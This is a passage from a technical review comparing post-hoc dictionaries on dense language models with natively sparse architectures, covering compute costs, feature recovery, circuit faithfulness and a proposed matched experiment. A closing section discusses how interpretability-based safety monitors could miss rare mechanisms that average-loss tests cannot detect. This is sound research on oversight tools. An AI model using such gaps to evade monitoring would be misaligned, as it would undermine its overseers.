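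The module adds little arithmetic to a large model, but its effect on the loss has to be measured separately. Ismail and colleagues trained models of three sizes with and without the module, keeping the data and transformer the same in each comparison. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same with and without it throughout training. They described the effect on loss as a modest, constant penalty at equal compute.

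The technical report repeats the comparison with more models, across three orders of magnitude of compute. It includes next-token models and diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. The fitted curves were as follows:

| Model | Exponent of loss against compute | Irreducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.86 |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 |
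| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 |

The concept models improved faster with compute than the models without concepts, so the gap between them narrowed. For the next-token models, each tenfold increase in compute reduced the gap by about 2% of the loss. Adebayo describes the effect as a small, fixed offset for each type of model, but if the gap were a constant percentage of the loss, the exponents with and without concepts would be equal.

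Adebayo attributes the difference to the smallest concept models, in which the module is larger than the transformer and is mostly wasted. If so, the tax falls with size at first, but the faster improvement should not continue indefinitely. The fitted irreducible losses are also hard to believe, since adding a concept module doesn't make text more predictable. The data barely constrain these values. For next-token models, the 90% confidence intervals are 0.5 to 1.6 nats with concepts and 1.5 to 1.9 without.

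The results suggest that the penalty for training a sparse model from the start isn't growing, at least in the range tested. They are less informative about the size of the penalty, because the exponents describe how steep the curves are, not how far apart they are.

### The 8-billion-parameter model

Guide Labs released its largest model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), which analyzes the model's structure, called it the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. In June, Guide Labs opened an invitation-only platform built on the model. Plant and Guo (2026) presented the platform as a research preview in *Introducing Clarity*.

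Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 21 days on 320 A100 chips. According to Adebayo, the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That is a good result for an interpretable model, but it doesn't show how much performance was lost by making the model interpretable, because the other models also differ in their data and training methods. Those differences could make the loss look smaller or larger than it is.

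Guide Labs also used much smaller models to predict that the model's loss would be 2.61 nats. The actual loss was 2.72. Because the smaller models had concept modules too, this tests how well the company can forecast its own models and doesn't show how they compare with dense ones. The error of 0.11 nats could also hide a small increase in loss from the module. Measuring that increase at this size would require training a second 8-billion-parameter diffusion model on the same data without the module. Neither model's loss would be directly comparable with next-token losses, because a diffusion model's loss is only an upper bound on how badly it predicts text.

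Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some measures of interpretability improved with scale. Models with more parameters detected labeled concepts more accurately and kept them more separate from the unlabeled ones. More training data brought the words that each concept promotes closer to its human label. In Steerling-8B, an automated judge rated this match 3.77 out of 5 on average. Most of these measures track properties that the training directly rewards, so the improvements show that the module got better at what it was trained to do. They provide little evidence about whether the dense transformer before it has become easier to understand.

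The arithmetic formula also leaves out the work of labeling the data. Guide Labs had to build the concept library and annotate more than a trillion tokens before training. Weight-sparse models and the Sparse Transformer don't require this work. Other developers could reuse the labels if they trained on the same text, but they would have to annotate any new data.

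## Comparing the two routes on equal terms

With one sparse-autoencoder reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Weight-sparse transformers perform like dense models trained with only 0.1–1% of theirs. These percentages come from very different experiments, but they suggest that explaining a dense model after training preserves the equivalent of a 10 to 100 times larger share of training compute than training a sparse one.

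| | GPT-4 with an autoencoder | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-equivalent fraction | 10% | 0.1–1% |
| Layers covered | One point in the residual stream | Every attention and MLP layer |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-2-style models, mostly with eight layers, trained on Python |
| Kind of sparsity | Few features active on each token | Few non-zero weights, mildly sparse activations |
| Interpretability reached | Many sampled features responded to unrelated things | Circuits for simple tasks about 16 times smaller than in dense models |
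| Who bears the cost | Whoever relies on the reconstruction | Every user of the model |
| What the cost leaves out | Training the dictionary | Searching for circuits |

These differences don't all favor the same route. The single splice makes the GPT-4 figure look better than it would for a whole network, but GPT-4's strength makes the figure look worse. The weight-sparse figure includes hardware time, some of which better software could save.

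Bushnaq and colleagues replaced every MLP in their four-layer model, which makes it a closer match for the weight-sparse models. When errors passed from layer to layer, the best transcoders kept slightly less than 8% of the compute, though the attention layers stayed dense.

### The cost of training the dictionary

The post-hoc route also has to pay for its dictionary. If pretraining takes compute $C_{\text{pre}}$ and the dictionary takes $C_{\text{dict}}$, the compute-equivalent fraction $f$ becomes

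$$f' = \frac{f}{1 + C_{\text{dict}}/C_{\text{pre}}}$$

For Gemma 2 2B, this correction is small. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) lists 2 trillion tokens of pretraining for the model and 8 billion tokens for each of its public autoencoders with about 65,000 features. Each autoencoder has about 300 million weights. At six operations per weight per token, training one takes about $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 0.05% of the compute for pretraining. Autoencoders for all 26 layers take about 1.2%. Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for a cross-layer transcoder on the same model is about the same share. The correction therefore lowers a fraction of 10% to about 9.9%.

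Training the dictionary takes little compute only at current sizes. Under the GPT-4 scaling law, halving the reducible part of the reconstruction error takes about 70 times as many features and 16 times as many tokens, or about 1,100 times as much compute. If the same scaling held for Gemma 2 2B, halving that error would raise the dictionary's training compute from 1.2% of the model's pretraining compute to about 13 times the pretraining compute.

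Reaching a low loss may take much less data than this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 97.2% of loss recovered after training on 5 million tokens and 97.6% after 25 million. But those autoencoders had about 1,900 and 2,000 active features per token, far too many for a person to read, and the paper cautions that similar behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

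### A low error with the wrong features

Two descriptions of a model can have the same loss but differ in how well they match the model. Korznikov and colleagues could test this directly because they know the true features of their Sparse Transformer, which are its own neurons.

They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder to reproduce the output of the middle layer, which has 8,192 neurons. Both had 8,192 features with 8 active, exactly matching the layer. For each neuron, the researchers found the most similar learned feature, and then averaged the similarities:

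$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(v_i, r_j)$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ adds to the output, and $r_j$ is a learned direction. Perfect recovery scores 1, and random directions would score about 0.24 with this many features and dimensions.

The transcoder's features had a cosine similarity of 0.709 to the ones the layer uses. The autoencoder's had a similarity of 0.465, an angle of about 62 degrees. Both had low reconstruction error, about 1% for the transcoder and 4% for the autoencoder. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a layer's output closely with features quite unlike the ones the layer uses.

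The test should have suited the autoencoder, because the output was a sparse sum and the autoencoder could have learned the correct dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder can lower its error by using geometrically convenient directions, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce how the layer responds to its inputs. The transcoder also did better with 4 or 16 active features and with two other sparsity rules, so its advantage doesn't depend on having exactly the same form as the layer.

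Even the transcoder only partly recovered the neurons in a layer that the researchers had designed to be easy to read, and a dense layer is probably harder. Someone studying the Sparse Transformer itself can read the neurons directly, without a dictionary. However, the experiment measured reconstruction error in one layer of a small model, not the rise in loss from splicing the reconstruction into the model.

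### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one. The dense layer had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the sparse layer, and any number of them could be active at once. The dense model that matched the Sparse Transformer's loss also had 1,024 neurons per layer. The dense copy reproduced the sparse layer's output with an error of 7.8%.

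The compression preserved the features but made the neurons much harder to interpret. When a sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the copy's activity. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined body parts that follow "own", verbs that follow "they", time expressions that follow "upon", and words that follow "together".

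This mixing had some structure. A dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of its sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control. Sparse neurons that were often active together also tended to share dense neurons. This is encouraging for the post-hoc route because a regular mixture should be easier to undo than an arbitrary one.

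Training a transcoder on the dense copy and comparing the result with the sparse original would show how much of the mixing the transcoder can undo. The recovery test didn't measure this because it used only the sparse layer.

### How many sparse weights have a clear role

Researchers can test models trained sparse from the start just as strictly. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim asked whether a single weight has a role that a short description can capture.

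The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then examined those places and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is `import` or `from`". Each rule was a short Python function that they could run on any text.

To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then calculated the loss recovered for that single weight relative to removing it completely. They repeated this, keeping the weight only where the rule didn't apply. A good rule scored at least 0.75 on the first measure and at most 0.25 on the second. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of all tokens, which excluded vague descriptions.

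The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

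(The paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns.)

Drori's two models make the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model had about six times as many reliably interpretable weights as the dense one. Most of the apparent successes in dense models disappeared on new text.

The descriptions can be specific. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights, with different weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

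Still, 85–90% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had no reliable description. The true share of interpretable weights may be higher, because the rules could check only for particular nearby tokens and couldn't express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person". The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. Even a correct rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

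Raw dense weights are also a weak baseline, because nobody taking the post-hoc route expects to interpret them. A fairer test would apply the same scoring to the connections between transcoder features.

### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

Small circuits are the main evidence that weight-sparse models are interpretable. In early 2026, a researcher repeated Gao and colleagues' experiments and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones at the same task loss. But further tests suggested that the pruning method, which searches for the smallest circuit that can do a task, sometimes finds circuits that the full model doesn't use.

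One test used a nonsense task. The model normally completes a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". The researcher changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, a pairing the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was only a little harder.

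Other circuits did a real task differently from the full model. One attention head attended mainly to the person's name in the full model, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every earlier word and relied on components that responded only to names. Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. For example, one node tracked the gender of the first person mentioned, which it had not done in the full model.

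The pruned circuits failed most clearly on new prompts. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. The researcher pruned the model 100 times, using only sentences with one man and one woman, and kept the 77 circuits that did well on them. When both people had the same gender, many of these circuits got almost every sentence wrong, although the full model got 81% right. These circuits apparently picked the opposite of the second person's gender.

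The problem seems to lie in the pruning method rather than in sparse training. The search rewards any set of nodes that gives the right answer, including sets that work only because the nodes that would have canceled their effect were removed. The researcher also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The researcher later thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits. One proposed remedy is to remove random or deliberately harmful subsets of the supposedly unused nodes, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for their weight decomposition.

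Circuit size has the same weakness as reconstruction error, because pruning can produce a small circuit with the wrong mechanism, just as an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features.

### Sparse CLIP and autoencoders

Several papers compare the two routes directly, but often on different models. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the image model CLIP whose final output is sparse. They made the last layer 72 times wider (55,296 dimensions) and set negative values to zero. After training, fewer than 1% of the dimensions were active on a typical input.

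They trained a dense model of the same design for comparison. For the post-hoc route, they tested a public autoencoder on one of OpenAI's CLIP models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Native, classifying images | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| Native, finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 |
| Native, finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 |
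| Post-hoc, classifying images | 57.5 | 56.6 |

The native model lost nothing on classification but lost two to three points on retrieval. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because it concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several subjects. Its features were also somewhat more coherent than the autoencoder's. Pictures that activated the same feature had an average similarity of 0.549, compared with 0.519 for the autoencoder and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole.

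The comparison with the autoencoder is loose, because OpenAI's model is smaller and the autoencoder was trained only on ImageNet pictures. The wider layer also adds 14% to the parameters of the image network, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether this explains the gains. More importantly, only the final layer is sparse. As with Guide Labs' concept module, a dense transformer still does most of the computation. An output layer can evidently be made sparse with little loss of performance, but making the whole network sparse is a much stronger constraint.

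### Checking Monet's comparison with Gemma

Monet is a language model that divides each MLP into 262,144 tiny experts, each built by combining two smaller parts. Park and colleagues trained it and ordinary Llama-style models of similar size on the same 100 billion tokens. They also tested Gemma 2 2B with its public autoencoders inserted.

The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Guessing would score about 31.7%, so the last column shows what share of the dense model's advantage over guessing remains.

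| Sparse model | Dense score | Sparse score | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, 850 million parameters | 46.3 | 45.3 | 93% |
| Monet, 1.4 billion | 48.4 | 47.8 | 96% |
| Monet, 4.1 billion | 52.0 | 51.1 | 96% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP autoencoders | 57.1 | 47.3 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 2B, residual-stream autoencoders | 57.1 | 33.7 | 8% |

(The last column is calculated from the reported scores. The Monet rows use the better of its two designs.)

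Gemma's score dropped much more than one would expect from a single splice, so the native route's apparently decisive win may be misleading. Delisle and Tan found that splicing into one layer of the same model raised its loss by only 0.089 nats, whereas scores near guessing suggest a model that has almost stopped working.

In a LessWrong write-up of *Monet*, the writer suspected that Park and colleagues had run Gemma through all of its autoencoders at once, so that the errors accumulated. A commenter had seen a similar drop when using reconstructed activations. Neither tested this explanation for Gemma's score, but it fits what happened when Chen and colleagues put several autoencoders into Llama. If it's right, the table fairly compares whole-network sparsity in both models, but it doesn't show the effect of splicing in just one autoencoder.

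A second experiment is less fair to the post-hoc route. Park and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of one subject at a time, such as biology or law. Monet lost accuracy mostly in the chosen subject, while Gemma lost accuracy in nearly every subject, by about the same amount whichever one was chosen. This suggests that the reconstruction caused most of Gemma's damage, not the edit. The researchers could have avoided that damage by adding only the edit's effect to the original activations, which keeps the information the reconstruction loses.

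The evidence that Monet is readable is also thin. The paper shows experts for chemical compounds and US states but, as the LessWrong writer pointed out, doesn't measure how many experts have one clear meaning. The removal experiments suggest that many experts specialize by subject, which is a weaker property.

### Both routes on the same data

A fairer comparison uses the same data and the same test of interpretability for both routes. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, did this with small language models trained on written records of chess games. The board position is known at every move, so researchers can check whether a single neuron or feature tracks a fact such as where a piece stands.

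At a similar total parameter count, a model with wide MLP layers scored 0.53 on this test, while a narrower model with an autoencoder scored 0.45. However, the wide layer had 8,192 neurons and the autoencoder had only 4,096 features. The test uses the best unit for each fact, so having more units helps.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) reported a similar comparison on ordinary text and code. Its natively sparse design, MoWE, has 768 small experts in each of 19 layers. Each expert reads the whole residual stream but writes to one of its 768 coordinates. The model uses 38 experts on each token.

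The researchers trained a dense model, a standard mixture-of-experts model and MoWE on the same 10 billion tokens. They also trained autoencoders with 12,288 features, 38 of them active, on the MLP outputs of the dense model and MoWE.

To measure readability, a language model described each coordinate or feature from 20 passages that activated it strongly, then judged how well the description fitted 20 new ones. Some descriptions are so broad that they fit almost anything, so the researchers corrected the score:

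$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

Here $r$ is the score with the right description, and $q$ is the score with a description borrowed from another coordinate.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Parameters | Readability of coordinates | Readability of autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 104 million | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| MoWE | 2.417 | 274 million | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 364 million | 0.268 | not tested |

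MoWE's own coordinates were about as readable as the dense model's autoencoder features, and MoWE had a slightly lower loss. On these figures, training the model sparse from the start doesn't increase loss, and it doesn't need a dictionary.

Whether MoWE raises or lowers the loss depends on which model a developer would otherwise train. Its loss is 0.035 nats lower than the dense model's but about 0.20 nats higher than the standard mixture of experts'. MoWE uses about the same arithmetic per token as the dense model, but has 2.6 times as many parameters. The standard mixture of experts also benefits from extra parameters, with a third more than MoWE and only 3.3% more arithmetic. Part of its advantage over MoWE is probably due to MoWE making each expert write to its own coordinate.

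The readability scores also don't measure how many concepts each method covers. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as MoWE has coordinates in each layer, so it may cover many more concepts even if the average feature is slightly harder to describe. The test uses only strong activations, and weaker ones often have other meanings. MoWE's attention layers are dense, and later layers can mix its coordinates again. Still, Mankash and colleagues show that MoWE can reduce the need for a dictionary. A dictionary can also be useful alongside MoWE, since an autoencoder trained on MoWE was the most readable of all.

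### A matched experiment

A fair comparison would give both routes the same total compute and judge their explanations in the same way. It could run as follows:

1. Choose a training text, a tokenizer and several compute budgets. Measure compute in hardware time as well as arithmetic.
2. Train dense models at each budget, tuning the learning rate each time. Their losses give the curve for converting nats into compute.
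3. Train native models at the same budgets, with their own tuning and several levels of sparsity.
4. For the post-hoc route, train slightly smaller dense models and spend the rest of each budget on transcoders for every MLP. If the native models have sparse attention, make the dense models' attention sparse too.
5. Measure the loss of each native model, each intact dense model and each replacement model on the same new text. Replace every token's activations and let errors pass from layer to layer.
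6. Score the features, neurons or weights with the same judge, on the same passages, including weak activations. Report how many concepts they cover as well as how clear each one is.
7. Extract circuits for the same tasks, then test them on new kinds of prompt and with random parts of the remaining network removed.
8. Repeat everything with several random starts, and compare the losses of models with similar readability and faithfulness.

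The last step matters because either route can lower its loss by becoming less sparse. At a readability level $\rho$ and a total budget $C$, the two taxes are

$$T_{\text{post}}(\rho) = L_{\text{replacement}}(C, \rho) - L_{\text{dense}}(C), \qquad T_{\text{native}}(\rho) = L_{\text{native}}(C, \rho) - L_{\text{dense}}(C)$$

The researchers should also report the loss of the intact dense model in step 4, since that is the model most people would use.

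A small version of this comparison would need little new training, because Korznikov and colleagues released all 35 of their models. By their fitted law, the main Sparse Transformer's loss is about 0.14 nats higher than that of a dense model of the same width. Transcoders with 8 active features could be trained for all five MLP layers of that dense model. The post-hoc route would be better on this test if replacing every MLP with its transcoder raised the loss by less than 0.14 nats and the features were equally readable.

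The best comparable transcoders in Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model added 0.32 nats to its loss. That would favor training a model sparse from the start, but their model learned from much more varied text than children's stories, so the result could easily differ if both routes used the same training text.

### How the answer depends on use

For monitoring, the post-hoc route has a clear advantage because users keep the original dense model. The extra work is training and running the monitor, which should be judged by whether it detects the behavior in question. A large rise in loss when the reconstructions are spliced into the model suggests the monitor might miss something, but a monitor for one kind of behavior doesn't need to reconstruct everything else.

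In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving from full explanations of networks towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

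The two routes are more evenly matched when the goal is to explain a single output. With a dense model, researchers can trace the answer through a local replacement model. The average performance lost by splicing in reconstructions then matters less than how much of that particular answer came from reconstruction errors. A natively sparse model can give a simpler explanation with no error term, but only of its own answer. It can help explain a deployed dense model's answer only if bridges or some other method reliably connect the two models.

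Certifying that a model will *never* do something is much harder, and average loss is a poor guide to it. If a dictionary misses a mechanism that matters on one token in a million and changes the loss there by 10 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats, too little for any splice test to detect. Certification by the post-hoc route therefore requires accounting for everything in the reconstruction error at every layer. A fully weight-sparse model has no such error, so in principle someone could inspect all of it. But most of its non-zero weights still lack a reliable description, so having no reconstruction error isn't yet enough to certify it.

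If a company deploys the sparse substitute itself, the post-hoc route loses its main advantage, and the two routes should be compared on loss, running costs and how much of the network is readable. A widely used model can cost more to run than to train. Running costs are a serious disadvantage for weight-sparse transformers, but a much smaller one for MoWE. A replacement model also has to run its large dictionaries on every token, and the compute-equivalent fraction leaves out that computation.
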